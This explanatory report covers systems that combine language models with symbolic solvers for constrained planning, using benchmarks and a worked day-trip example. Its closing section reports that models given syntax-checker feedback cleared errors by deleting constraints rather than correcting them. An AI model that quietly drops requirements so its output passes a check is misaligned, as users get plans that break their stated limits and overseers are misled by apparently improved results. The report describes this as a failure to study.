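# Combining language models with symbolic search for constrained planning

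## What a constrained plan is and what a solver guarantees

A hybrid planner is a system in which a language model and a solver share the work of making a plan. The language model, a large language model (LLM) of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, reads a person's request in ordinary words. The solver is a program that searches a formally stated problem for a solution, and it builds a plan that respects fixed limits, such as a budget, a museum's opening hours, or the rule that one job has to finish before another can start. The encoding is the formal version of the request that passes between the two. Some systems use a checker, instead of a solver or alongside one, to test a finished or partial plan against the encoding. The simpler alternative is direct planning, in which the language model writes the plan itself without a solver.

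Symbolic solvers are much older than language models. Helmert and Röger (2025), in *A1. Organizational Matters*, the opening slides of a planning course at the University of Basel, trace planning back to the General Problem Solver, which Herbert Simon, J.C. Shaw and Allen Newell created in 1959. It was the first program to separate its knowledge of a problem from its strategy for solving it. Planners still work that way, and hybrid planning depends on this separation because it lets a language model supply the description of the problem without changing the search.

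### Plans, constraints and preferences

A planning task has an initial state, a set of actions that change the state, and a goal. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one where the goal holds. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gives the example of a truck in Paris and a package bound for London, where the plan is to load the package, drive to London and unload it. In a day trip or a work schedule, the difficulty lies more in fitting the activities together, and a plan is a list of activities with a start time for each.

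A hard constraint is a condition that every acceptable plan must meet. A preference, or soft constraint, improves a plan that meets it, but a plan that doesn't is still acceptable. The same wish can be treated as either, and the choice can determine whether an acceptable plan exists. Son and Pontelli (2005), in *Planning with Preferences using Logic Programming*, consider a traveller who has to reach the airport and would rather take a taxi than drive. If the taxi is a preference and none is available, the traveller drives. If the taxi is a hard constraint, there is no acceptable plan, even though the traveller could still drive to the airport.

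A feasible plan meets all the hard constraints. To compare feasible plans, a solver needs an objective, which is a single number computed from the preferences. The search maximises or minimises this number. A feasible plan is optimal if no other feasible plan has a better objective value, so several plans can tie for optimal. Planning that accepts any feasible plan is called satisficing planning.

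### A day trip in full

Suppose a visitor is free from 10:00 to 16:00 and has 30 euros to spend. The visitor can choose which of four places to visit, and each place has a score for how much the visitor wants to see it. Travel between any two places takes 30 minutes. The day begins at the first place and ends at the last.

| Place | Visit | Cost | Open | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum A | 2 h | €18 | 10:00–13:00 | 5 |
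| Garden B | 2 h | free | 10:00–18:00 | 2 |
| Tower C | 1 h | €15 | 14:00–18:00 | 4 |
| Gallery D | 2 h | €12 | 12:00–17:00 | 4 |

The hard constraints are the money, the six hours, the travel time and the opening hours. The scores express preferences, and the objective is their sum.

A natural method is to keep choosing the highest-scoring place that the visitor can still afford. Museum A comes first and leaves 12 euros. The tower and the gallery both score 4, but the tower costs 15 euros, so the gallery is next. The visitor is in the museum from 10:00 to 12:00 and in the gallery from 12:30 to 14:30, for a total score of 9. After another half hour of travel, one hour would remain. The garden needs two hours, and the tower would fit but is still too expensive.

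The best plan leaves out the museum, the place the visitor wants most. It covers the garden from 10:00 to 12:00, the gallery from 12:30 to 14:30 and the tower from 15:00 to 16:00. It costs 27 euros and scores 10. These three visits only work in this order. They leave no spare time, so the first must start at 10:00, when only the garden is open. The tower is still closed at 12:30, so the gallery must come second.

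Showing that 10 is optimal takes a separate argument, since a better plan might exist. Only four combinations score more than 10: A with B and C, A with B and D, A with C and D, and all four places. Three of these contain both the museum and the tower, which together cost 33 euros. The fourth, A with B and D, costs exactly 30 euros but needs six hours of visits and one of travel. None of the four is feasible, so 10 is optimal. A solver that reports an optimal plan has completed the same kind of argument, usually a much longer one.

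### Why the candidates multiply

There are 65 ways to choose some of the four places and put them in order, counting the empty day, and only 11 are feasible. A person can check 65 by hand. With ten places the number is 9,864,101. With twenty it is about 6.6 × 10^18, and a computer that tested a billion orderings a second would need about 210 years to test them all.

Each further choice multiplies the number of possible plans. In Son and Pontelli's example, a traveller with ten ways to cover each leg of a three-leg journey has 1,000 plans. With ten legs, there would be ten billion. The number of possible states also grows exponentially. A world described by *n* yes-or-no facts has 2^*n* possible states, and Helmert and Röger mention standard test problems with more than 10^200 reachable states.

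Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a plan exists is, in general, PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, with no limit on time, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class. Helmert and Röger (2025), in *B7. Computational Complexity of Planning*, note that no polynomial-time algorithm can therefore solve every planning task unless P = PSPACE, which few computer scientists expect. Deciding whether a plan exists below a given cost is also in PSPACE. In practice, however, many tasks that are trivial when any plan will do are too hard for planners that must return the cheapest one, according to lecture slides from Linköping University (2022).

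These statements are about the worst case. Solvers are useful because they rarely need to check candidates one at a time. In the day trip, the museum and the tower together exceed the budget, so a solver can rule out 38 of the 65 orderings at once. A good solver finds many such shortcuts, but it may run for a very long time on a problem that has few of them.

### Soundness and completeness

A sound method returns only valid plans, and a complete method finds a plan whenever one exists. The two properties are independent, and neither concerns plan quality. Silver (2025), in *Planning in Factored Spaces*, a Princeton lecture, introduces the terms with a deliberately naive planner that picks applicable actions at random until it reaches the goal. This planner is sound because any plan it returns is valid, but the plan may be very long, and the planner never stops if the goal is unreachable.

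Completeness matters most when no valid plan exists. Suppose the visitor insists on both the museum and the tower. If a complete solver finishes its search without finding a plan, it has shown that the request is impossible, and the visitor can stop looking and find more money. An incomplete method's failure to find a plan is only weak evidence that none exists.

Corrêa and colleagues point out that a language model that plans directly guarantees neither soundness nor completeness. In their experiments, they ran every generated plan through VAL, a plan validator, and discarded the failures. A checker can restore soundness because testing a plan is much easier than finding one. It cannot restore completeness, because if the model never proposes the garden, the gallery and the tower in that order, the checker has no valid plan to accept.

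Completeness also doesn't guarantee that a solver will finish in time. A solver that takes three days to find the optimal plan is of little use to someone standing outside the museum at 9:55. Practical systems therefore often use anytime search, which keeps the best plan found so far and can stop at any moment. Stopping early means giving up the proof that no better plan exists.

### The main families of solver

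Solvers accept different kinds of problem statement, and language models now write all the main kinds. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) lists systems that produce input for classical planners, theorem provers, logic solvers, optimisation software and schedulers.

**Classical planners** read PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from 1998 and gave planning competitions a common format. A domain file defines the types of object, the relations between them and the available actions, and a task file lists the actual objects, the initial state and the goal. Many planners then search forward from the initial state using a heuristic, an estimate used to choose which option to try first. PDDL works best when each action changes what is possible next, as loading the truck does.

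**SAT solvers** work with yes-or-no variables. A SAT problem is a set of clauses, each an "or" of variables or their negations, and the solver either finds values that make every clause true or proves that none exist. For example, in the day trip, the clause "not A or not C" means that the visitor cannot afford both the museum and the tower. According to the Linköping slides, a planner that uses a SAT solver sets a maximum plan length, checks whether a plan within that limit exists, and raises the limit until the answer is yes. If there is no plan, the loop does not stop on its own, since each "no" rules out only plans up to the current limit. (A plan never needs to pass through the same state twice, so the limit never needs to exceed 2^*n* − 1 steps, but a program can rarely search that far.) SMT, or satisfiability modulo theories, extends SAT with arithmetic and other theories, so an encoding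 can directly express the constraint that the gallery visit begins at least 30 minutes after the garden visit ends.

**MaxSAT** adds preferences. In its usual form for planning, hard clauses must all hold, and the solver satisfies as many soft clauses as it can. The day trip needs the weighted version, in which skipping the museum carries a penalty of 5 and skipping the garden a penalty of 2. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes six computing jobs that share one machine. One job has a preferred deadline at time 0, but two others must run before it, so no schedule can meet that deadline. A SAT solver that treated all the deadlines as hard would report failure, whereas a MaxSAT solver returns a schedule that misses this deadline and meets the other five.

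**Integer programming** states a problem as linear inequalities over variables, some or all of which must take whole-number values. Let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* each be 1 if the visitor goes to that place and 0 otherwise. The objective is to maximise 5*a* + 2*b* + 4*c* + 4*d*, and the budget is the inequality 18*a* + 15*c* + 12*d* ≤ 30. Opening hours and the end of the day become limits on start times, so a museum visit must begin between 10:00 and 11:00 and a tower visit between 14:00 and 15:00. Order is harder to express, because for any two chosen places either visit can come first, as long as it ends at least half an hour before the other begins. A standard way to write this uses an extra yes-or-no variable for each pair.

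**Constraint programming** accepts rules of that kind almost unchanged, including the rule that a set of activities may not overlap, so it suits timetables. *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026) compared language models writing for CP-SAT, a constraint-programming solver, with the same models writing PDDL 2.1, the version of PDDL that added durations and numbers. On tasks with durations and precedence constraints, the CP-SAT versions did better, and the choice of formal language made a larger difference than the choice of language model. The choice of solver family therefore affects results even when both languages can express the problem.

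### Preferences before language models

Planners could handle preferences before language models existed, but ordinary users had difficulty writing the input. In Son and Pontelli's language, someone who would rather not call a taxi from home writes always(¬occ(call_taxi(home))). A very similar formula, always(¬available_taxi(home)), means that they want no taxi ever to be available there, whoever called it.

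*Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) added preferences to PDDL, with a numerical penalty for violating each one. Its examples show that the position of a phrase can change how many violations are counted. Suppose every tourist should preferably visit Paris at some point. A plan in which five tourists never go there counts as one violation if "every tourist" is inside the preference, and as five if it is outside. Both versions are correct PDDL3, but a planner may choose different trips under them.

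Orvalho and colleagues say language models can fill a gap left by earlier systems, which gave strong guarantees but expected users to learn a specialised language or a rigid format. With a language model in front, the user can write "I'd like everyone to see Paris", and the model, rather than the user, decides where "every" goes in the formal constraint.

### What the guarantee covers

A solver's guarantee covers the encoding and data it received, but not whether they match what the user meant. Orvalho and colleagues apply this limit to their own method, whose plans are optimal for the problem as the language model encoded it. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, a 2026 study of faithfulness in logical reasoning, makes the same distinction for proofs. A formal system guarantees that a proof is valid, but not that the translation is faithful.

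Suppose the language model leaves travel time out of its encoding of the day trip. The solver then returns the museum, the garden and the gallery, back to back from 10:00 to 16:00, for exactly 30 euros and a score of 11. This plan is feasible and provably optimal for that encoding, but nobody can carry it out. The solver cannot detect the error because its input doesn't include the half-hour travel times.

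Language models have often made errors when translating descriptions into PDDL. *Planetarium* (2024), a benchmark for this task, found that 94.4% of the problems GPT-4o wrote looked valid but only 24.8% were correct. GPT-4o is now old and the benchmark covers only three simple domains, but the weakness persists in newer models. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes generated problems that a planner can read and solve even though they start from the wrong state, miss part of the goal or optimise the wrong quantity. The paper compares generated problems with reference encodings, which a benchmark's creators have written or verified. In runs with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, problems often passed the automatic checks, but their agreement with the references varied much more. A mismatch does not prove that a problem is wrong,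 because one task can have several correct encodings.

A faithful encoding can still use wrong data. If the tower actually closes at 15:30, the optimal plan fails at its last stop, and the museum and gallery, worth 9, would have been the best choice. The visitor may also have left out a requirement. The plan that scores 10 fills every minute from 10:00 to 16:00, so it leaves no time for lunch, which the visitor didn't mention.

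## Deciding whether a language model needs a solver at all

A language model that plans directly avoids encoding errors and the work of maintaining a solver. Researchers accepted these drawbacks of using a solver because early language models planned badly on their own. Recent models plan much better, and in one large test the best of them solved more problems than the strongest classical planners. Whether a solver's benefits justify its drawbacks now depends on the task.

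### The case that language models cannot plan

*Position: LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument against direct planning. Part of the argument is theoretical. A language model spends about the same computation on each token (a small piece of text), however hard the problem is. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that such a system cannot be reasoning in any principled way, and that it approximately retrieves plans from its training data.

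"LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks" reports that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans for problems like those in planning competitions ran without errors and reached the goal. It also gives results for Blocksworld, a standard problem about restacking blocks, and for a disguised version with misleading names for the actions and objects. Without a worked example, Claude 3 Opus solved 356 of 600 ordinary problems and none of the disguised ones. Renaming makes no difference to a classical planner, so the paper interprets the drop as a sign that the model was retrieving plans rather than working them out.

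A model that could spot its own mistakes might still find a correct plan by trying again. But in an experiment on graph colouring, where linked points must have different colours, GPT-4 was no better at checking answers than at finding them. Asking it to criticise its own work made the results worse, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and ended with a wrong one. This is why the LLM-Modulo design has the model draft plans and uses outside checkers to test them.

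Kambhampati and colleagues argued that other researchers who reported that language models could plan had confused knowing about an activity with being able to schedule it. A model can list what a wedding needs without detecting that two of the items require the same person at the same time. When Kambhampati's team removed such interactions from the test problems, the models' plans improved.

TravelPlanner, a benchmark that Xie and colleagues published in 2024, tests planning on ordinary travel requests. Each of its 1,000 test requests sets limits such as a budget, a kind of transport or a cuisine, and the plan must also obey common sense. In one mode the model has to look up the travel information, while in the easier "sole-planning" mode the prompt contains all of it. *TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best early pass rate was 4.4% even in the easier mode.

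The models usually met most constraints but missed a few. *CARL* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o met 84.7% of the commonsense constraints and 53.6% of the hard ones, but only 7.8% of its plans met them all. Small error rates compound quickly, so if a plan has ten independent constraints and the model has an 85% chance of meeting each, it meets all ten in only about 20% of plans.

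### Frontier models against classical planners

Corrêa and colleagues ran a much harder version of the competition test on newer models. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that no model could have seen the answers. Their Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in the tasks earlier studies commonly used, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 steps.

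Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and only plans that passed the validator VAL counted. The three classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. Two of them, Scorpion Maidu and DecStar, had won tracks of the 2023 competition, and the third, LAMA, is a common baseline.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, more than the symbolic planners Scorpion Maidu (234) and DecStar (227). GPT-5 solved 205, one more than the planner LAMA. GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 only 20, so most of the GPT family's improvement came in one generation.

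The researchers then replaced every name with a random string. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to 231 and GPT-5 to 152, while the planners' results stayed the same. The totals hide large differences between domains:

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Best of the three planners | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: restack blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack: serve sandwiches, respecting allergies | 31 | 44 | 40 |
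| Floortile: paint a floor with robots | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic: run a lift | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers: collect samples and send data | 34 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban: push boxes onto targets | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner: collect spanners and tighten nuts | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport: deliver packages | 33 | 30 | 34 |

Gemini did best in domains with repetitive patterns of action, such as Childsnack and Spanner. The planners were clearly ahead in Rovers, Miconic and Sokoban. The best planner scores in the eight domains add up to 253, more than Gemini's total. This matters to anyone who solves one kind of problem repeatedly and can find out which planner suits it. Using whichever did better in each domain, Gemini or the best planner, would have solved 282 problems.

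Scrambling the names did not fully rule out memory, because Gemini's reasoning often identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone. It never identified the other four domains. With scrambled names, Gemini solved a net seven fewer tasks in each group, whereas the loss should have been larger in the unidentified domains if recognition explained its success.

These results overturn the empirical claim that language models cannot plan. The theoretical argument is also much weaker now. Kambhampati and colleagues exclude step-by-step reasoning in a footnote, on the grounds that it changes the prompt or the training, but current models routinely reason that way. Even if the computation per token is constant, a model can do more computation by generating more tokens. Gemini generated many more on the scrambled tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536.

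The planners still use far fewer computing resources. They ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. Corrêa and colleagues put the difference in energy and waiting time at several orders of magnitude.

The test also left out much of what people want from a planner. It had no optimal-planning tasks, so any valid plan counted, however long. No task involved durations or numerical quantities, so nothing in the test resembled the day trip's opening hours and 30-euro budget. The models received a complete formal description of each task, which a person asking for a weekend in Rome does not provide.

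### Whether the plan has to be the best one

Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners still hold a decisive advantage in optimal planning. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, found an exception. At Google DeepMind, they gave Gemini 3 Pro Blocksworld problems whose shortest solution they could calculate with a formula:

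shortest plan = 2 × (blocks lying on top of the target blocks) + 2 × (target blocks − 1)

Moving an obstructing block to the table takes two actions, and so does placing each target block after the first. In one problem with 50 blocks, seven blocks cover one target and three cover the other. The shortest plan therefore has 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 22 actions.

Gemini found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 target blocks. LAMA began to fail or return longer plans at about 25 target blocks, and a planner that guarantees optimal plans solved none of the problems within the 60-second limit. The size of Gemini's advantage is less clear because Bohnet and colleagues report results that are hard to reconcile. They write that its successful plans are optimal in length, but also that it solved about 58% of the problems in this set and only 21% optimally.

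The problems were also unusually easy to split into separate steps. Each tower had one target block, so the model could dig out the blocks one by one and then stack them, without any choice affecting another. When the researchers put two targets in each tower, the success rate held, but the share of optimal solutions fell to 10%, and valid plans were typically 25–35% longer than necessary. Most timetables are closer to the second case. In the day trip, for example, choosing the museum rules out visiting the tower.

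Older models had similar trouble with city routes. *ItinBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on planning visits to Philadelphia. About 60% of the plans were valid when the prompt supplied all the information, and the routes were 15–38% longer than they needed to be.

Even an optimal plan from a language model comes without a proof. Bohnet and colleagues could recognise one only because they had the formula.

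### What a solver adds to a model that can already plan

The best evidence on whether a language model needs a solver compares the same model with and without one. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, built a pipeline in which a language model turns a request into PDDL, a classical planner solves it, and further calls to the model repair the PDDL if something goes wrong. They tested it on four sets of problems from PlanBench, the benchmark used for much of Kambhampati and colleagues' evidence.

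| PlanBench problems solved | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Disguised logistics | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |

The planner greatly improved GPT-5.4's results but raised Gemini 3 Flash's average by only about 0.1 percentage points, because Gemini made almost no errors without it. A solver's value depends on the model as well as the task, so a team that changes models should repeat the comparison.

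Small differences in this table mean little, because a language model graded the plans. When GPT-5-mini regraded the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the pass rate without a planner varied by 6.8 points on average, which is far too little to explain a rise from 21% to 90%.

The pipeline gave these two models no clear advantage on scheduling meetings or planning multi-city trips. GPT-5.4 improved slightly on calendars, from 82.9% to 85.3%, and got slightly worse on meetings, from 85.3% to 81.3%. On trips it scored about 5% alone and 3% with the planner. These scores are low partly because the answer key counts a travel day as a day in both cities, while La Malfa and colleagues found that GPT models tend to count it only in the first.

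Adding a solver can also lower a good model's success rate. On long Sokoban puzzles, the older Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 78% alone and 20% through the solver pipeline. Describing a puzzle in PDDL may be harder for a model than solving it.

On a narrow, well-defined task, a solver can let a small model compete with much larger ones. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, trained Llama 3.1-8B to write PDDL problems for the planner Fast Downward. The combination solved 78.0% of problems in a logistics test, while the best of six larger models planning directly solved 56.8%. It led DeepSeek-R1 by only 99.0% to 98.9% on air-travel problems, and GLM-5 by 87.3% to 82.0% on disguised Blocksworld. Jiang and colleagues warn that the comparison is uneven because only their system had a planner. Its translation task was also easier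 than most, because a program had generated the logistics and air-travel descriptions from the PDDL with fixed templates.

Larger language models may not be much better than smaller ones at working out which facts and actions are reachable at all. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions about planning. Larger models and longer reasoning brought clear gains on whether an action is possible and what it changes, but hardly any on reachability. A planner needs to judge reachability to recognise an impossible request, so that it can tell the user that the request can't be met and why. The finding may not extend to frontier models, which are much larger than those tested.

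### Requests that do not arrive in PDDL

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that outscored the planners, looks much weaker when it has to assemble a journey from live information. *LiveGeo* (2026) is a benchmark for agents that use tools to answer geographic requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best at judging whether a trip was feasible, scoring 97.1%, but its pass rate was only about 19–21% on most checks of the route itself. The newer Gemini 3.7 Flash showed the same pattern. The task also requires finding the right facts, so a solver would address only some of the failures.

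More recent models have not closed the gap in practical planning. On *MobilePA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that plan complex tasks on a phone, GPT-6 Astra scored 76.9%, Claude Opus 5 75.7% and Claude Fable 5 74.5%. These scores combine tool use, memory, stored skills and helper agents, and the benchmark includes no solver-based system for comparison. *TravelEval* (2026) found only marginal gains in travel planning from GPT-4o to GPT-5, but found that external tools helped an agent resolve conflicts between constraints.

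A solver can do little for some kinds of plans. *MA-Bench* (2026) tests models on writing operational plans for crisis scenarios and grades the plans against a list of decisions that a planning staff would expect. The best of sixteen models, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right, and every plan contained several serious mistakes. Much of the difficulty lies in deciding what matters, which nobody has expressed as constraints that a solver could use.

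### Training the model instead

A third option is to train the language model to respect constraints. Qi and colleagues' method, CARL, does this with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and a reward makes the better ones more likely in future. The reward has two parts:

reward = R_task + α × D_KL[ π(plan | full request) ‖ π(plan | request without constraints) ]

R_task is 1 if the plan is valid and 0 otherwise. The second part uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, to compare the model's probabilities for a plan with and without the constraints in the request. If deleting "no more than 30 euros" doesn't change these probabilities, the model was ignoring the budget and earns no bonus. The weight α is only 0.001, and at 0.01 performance fell well below that of ordinary training.

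Training with CARL on 45 TravelPlanner requests raised the small model Qwen3-8B's score on 180 test requests from 2.2% to 56.1%. Ordinary reinforcement learning, using only the first part of the reward, reached 45.0%, so it accounts for most of the gain.

A hybrid planner that used GPT-4 and an SMT solver did much better on TravelPlanner, at 93.3%, but took 245 seconds per request, compared with 10 for CARL. The hybrid planner also had to gather its own information, while CARL received everything in the prompt, so the comparison probably favors CARL.

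The training carried over poorly to TripCraft, a harder travel benchmark with real timetables and events, where the same model passed 1.1% of requests, up from zero. An encoding might also need changes to handle TripCraft's new constraints, but the solver would still work.

TripScore uses requests from real customers to test the effect of training. Qu and colleagues, mostly at the travel company Trip.com, collected 219 free-form requests, including one for a Harry Potter trail, and added 1,000 synthetic ones to the test set. They count a plan as delivered if it has the right format and uses only the supplied facts, then check delivered plans for common sense, including opening hours. The delivery rate multiplied by the share of delivered plans that pass this check gives the share of requests that end in a usable plan.

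On the synthetic requests, that share was about 72% for GPT-4o alone and 80% for a trained Qwen3-14B. Two hybrid planners, also using GPT-4o, reached about 37% and 57%. Nearly all the plans they delivered were sensible, but the planners often delivered none because their strict constraints left no feasible plan. In preliminary tests on the real requests, hybrids delivered a plan only about 1% of the time. Qu and colleagues blame the variety of the requests, which made it hard for the model to infer workable rules, and say they could not put much effort into the prompts. The 1% therefore suggests that translating requests into rules can be a serious obstacle, but it isn't a fair estimate of what hybrids can do.

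Training did not give the best results on the real requests either. The trained Qwen3-14B produced usable plans for about 71% of them, taking 14 seconds each. GPT-4o with an LLM-Modulo checking loop produced usable plans for about 82%, but took 62 seconds each.

### Choosing for a particular task

Whether a language model needs a solver depends first on how formally the task is specified. If the activities, limits and goal are already in a database, as they are for lorry routes or a factory schedule, they are easy to translate into a solver's input, and a solver is the natural choice. If the request is a paragraph about a honeymoon, a language model should at least write the first draft. Many requests have both formal and informal parts, and a solver can then handle the dates and budget while the model picks romantic activities.

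The need for a solver also depends on whether any valid plan will do. For the day trip, most visitors would never notice a score of 9 instead of 10, but an airline that assigns crews every day would quickly notice a difference of that size. A user who needs proof that a plan is optimal, or that a request is impossible, needs a solver.

How much error is tolerable depends on the harm an invalid plan would do. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of Corrêa and colleagues' 360 tasks, almost a third. That rate may be acceptable when someone will read the plan and can ask for another, but it is unacceptable when software books non-refundable tickets as soon as the plan arrives, or when an error could send a nurse to two wards at once.

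Setting up a solver pays off only if it will be run enough times. Suppose that building and testing an encoding costs *S*, each later run costs *s*, and a plan written by a language model costs *m*. If *s* is less than *m*, the solver becomes cheaper after *S* / (*m* − *s*) runs. With a set-up cost of 500 euros, 1 cent per solver run and 50 cents per model-written plan, the break-even point is about 1,020 runs. A system that translates every request afresh saves much less. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) points out that many PDDL pipelines call a frontier model at every repair step, so their cost rises with the number of repairs.

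Finally, the decision depends on whether a checker exists. A checker makes direct planning much safer because the system can discard an invalid plan and ask for another. If there isn't one, someone has to write the constraints in a form that a program can test. That is also much of the work of encoding the problem for a solver, so a team that has built a checker can try a solver with less extra work.

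## Translating a request into constraints a solver can use

Suppose the visitor from the day trip writes, "I have 30 euros, I must see the gallery, and I need to be back by four." The language model first extracts a spending limit, a place to include and a deadline. It then matches the words to values in the data, so "the gallery" becomes Gallery D and "four" becomes 16:00. Next, it encodes the requirements as 18*a* + 15*c* + 12*d* ≤ 30, *d* = 1, and a limit on when the last visit ends.

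The encoding should then be checked for syntax and meaning. Checking syntax is easy because a parser or the solver itself will reject a badly formed encoding. Checking meaning is much harder. For example, "back by four" could be encoded in two well-formed ways, and a solver will solve either one. If the last visit must end by 16:00, the best plan is the garden, the gallery and the tower. If the visitor must be at a hotel half an hour away by 16:00, the last visit must end by 15:30, and the best plan is the museum and the gallery.

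*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that the gap Planetarium found between valid and correct PDDL also appears in other formal languages. In those studies, more than 90% of the formulas that models wrote in linear temporal logic, a language for conditions that hold over time, had valid syntax, but far fewer had the right meaning. Asking the user to resolve ambiguities and splitting the request into smaller parts both reduce errors, but neither guarantees a faithful translation. The survey lists proving a translation correct as an open problem.

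### The planner that nearly solved TravelPlanner

*Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a pipeline built around the SMT solver Z3. This pipeline is the hybrid planner that scored 93.3% on TravelPlanner in the comparison with CARL.

The language model in this pipeline does not go straight from the request to code. It first writes a list of steps in plain English, grouped under nine subjects such as destinations, dates and transport. For a five-day trip to two cities, the steps are to create three travel dates, put the first on day 0 and the last on day 4, and place the second somewhere in between. In a second stage, the model turns each step into Python code, which looks up flights, hotels and attractions and gives Z3 constraints such as:

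*t*₀ = 0, *t*₂ = 4, *t*₀ < *t*₁ < *t*₂

Z3 then solves these constraints. The model learns the procedure from three worked examples in its prompt, which people wrote by hand.

On TravelPlanner's 1,000 test requests, the pipeline passed 93.9% with Claude 3 Opus, 90.2% with GPT-4 and 67.8% with Mistral-Large. GPT-4 passed 4.4% when it planned directly. Hao and colleagues also tried adding a step to the pipeline in which the model first summarises the request as a form with fixed fields. With this step, GPT-4 passed 97.0%.

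The form helped because TravelPlanner's requests come from templates, and their constraints come from a fixed list: a total budget, 15 cuisines, five house rules, three room types and three kinds of transport between cities. The model mostly had to recognise which items a request mentioned. The handwritten examples already contained the harder modelling decisions, such as how travel dates relate to trip length.

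The pipeline adapted to some changes, though someone had to describe any new kind of constraint or task first. When GPT-4o reworded all the developers' instructions and examples in the prompts, but not the users' requests, GPT-4's pass rate on 180 validation requests fell only from 93.3% to 86.7%. The model could also write steps for new kinds of constraint, such as non-stop flights, after the researchers added a few lines describing them. With one travel example and a short description of each new task, GPT-4o found optimal solutions in 89% of 100 scenarios from four other areas, including warehouse work.

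### ChinaTravel and its constraint language

People planning real trips make open-ended requests. For the *ChinaTravel* benchmark, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 1,154 requests from people who described trips to Chinese cities in their own words. Student volunteers supplied 154, and the other 1,000 came through a survey company. The benchmark, presented in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICLR, has a database of 3,413 attractions, 4,655 restaurants and 4,124 hotels in ten cities.

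The benchmark has a small constraint language, based on Python, for expressing whatever people might ask for. Each constraint is a short program that reads a plan and returns true or false. The language supplies 35 functions that look up facts, such as the type, cost or end time of an activity, and ordinary Python combines them. For "spend no more than 1,000 yuan on meals", the program adds up the cost of every breakfast, lunch and dinner in the plan and tests whether the total is at most 1,000. TravelPlanner's menu cannot express this, because its only spending limit is for the whole trip.

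In one request, two people from Nanjing want to spend three days in Wuhan. They mainly want to see areas with some history, and they would also like to try the specialities that local people eat. The reference encoding amounts to this:

```
attraction_types = the type of every attraction in the plan
require: "historic site" is in attraction_types

cuisines = the cuisine of every breakfast, lunch and dinner
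require: "Hubei cuisine" is in cuisines
```

The request doesn't mention Hubei, so the model must supply the facts that Wuhan is in Hubei province and that the database lists the local food under that name. The encoding is also weaker than the request, because a plan with one historic site and two days of shopping would satisfy it, even though the travellers said history was their main interest.

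### Constraint dropping, inferred values and new combinations

Shao and colleagues tested translation mainly with two 2024 models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. Their pipeline runs a syntax checker on each encoding and returns any errors to the model, for up to five rounds. The loop reduced syntax errors but also made models drop constraints. Encodings by three smaller models, Qwen3-8B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, contained fewer constraints after each round. GPT-4o quickly reached zero errors but wrote about two fewer constraints per request than DeepSeek-V3.

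A model can clear an error message by deleting the faulty line instead of correcting it. If it deletes the budget constraint from the day trip, the encoding still parses, and the solver returns the museum, the gallery and the tower for 45 euros. This plan scores 13, while the best plan within the budget scores 10. Removing a constraint never makes the optimal score worse, so a team that looks only at scores could mistake a dropped constraint for an improvement.

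Other errors came from values that the user implied but did not name. For example, "local cuisine" means Benbang cuisine in Shanghai and Beijing cuisine in Beijing. If a family's children cannot eat spicy food, the encoding must exclude Sichuan and Chongqing restaurants. In the 1,000 survey requests, 78.4% of the constraint statements needed this kind of inference, compared with 5.4% in TravelPlanner.

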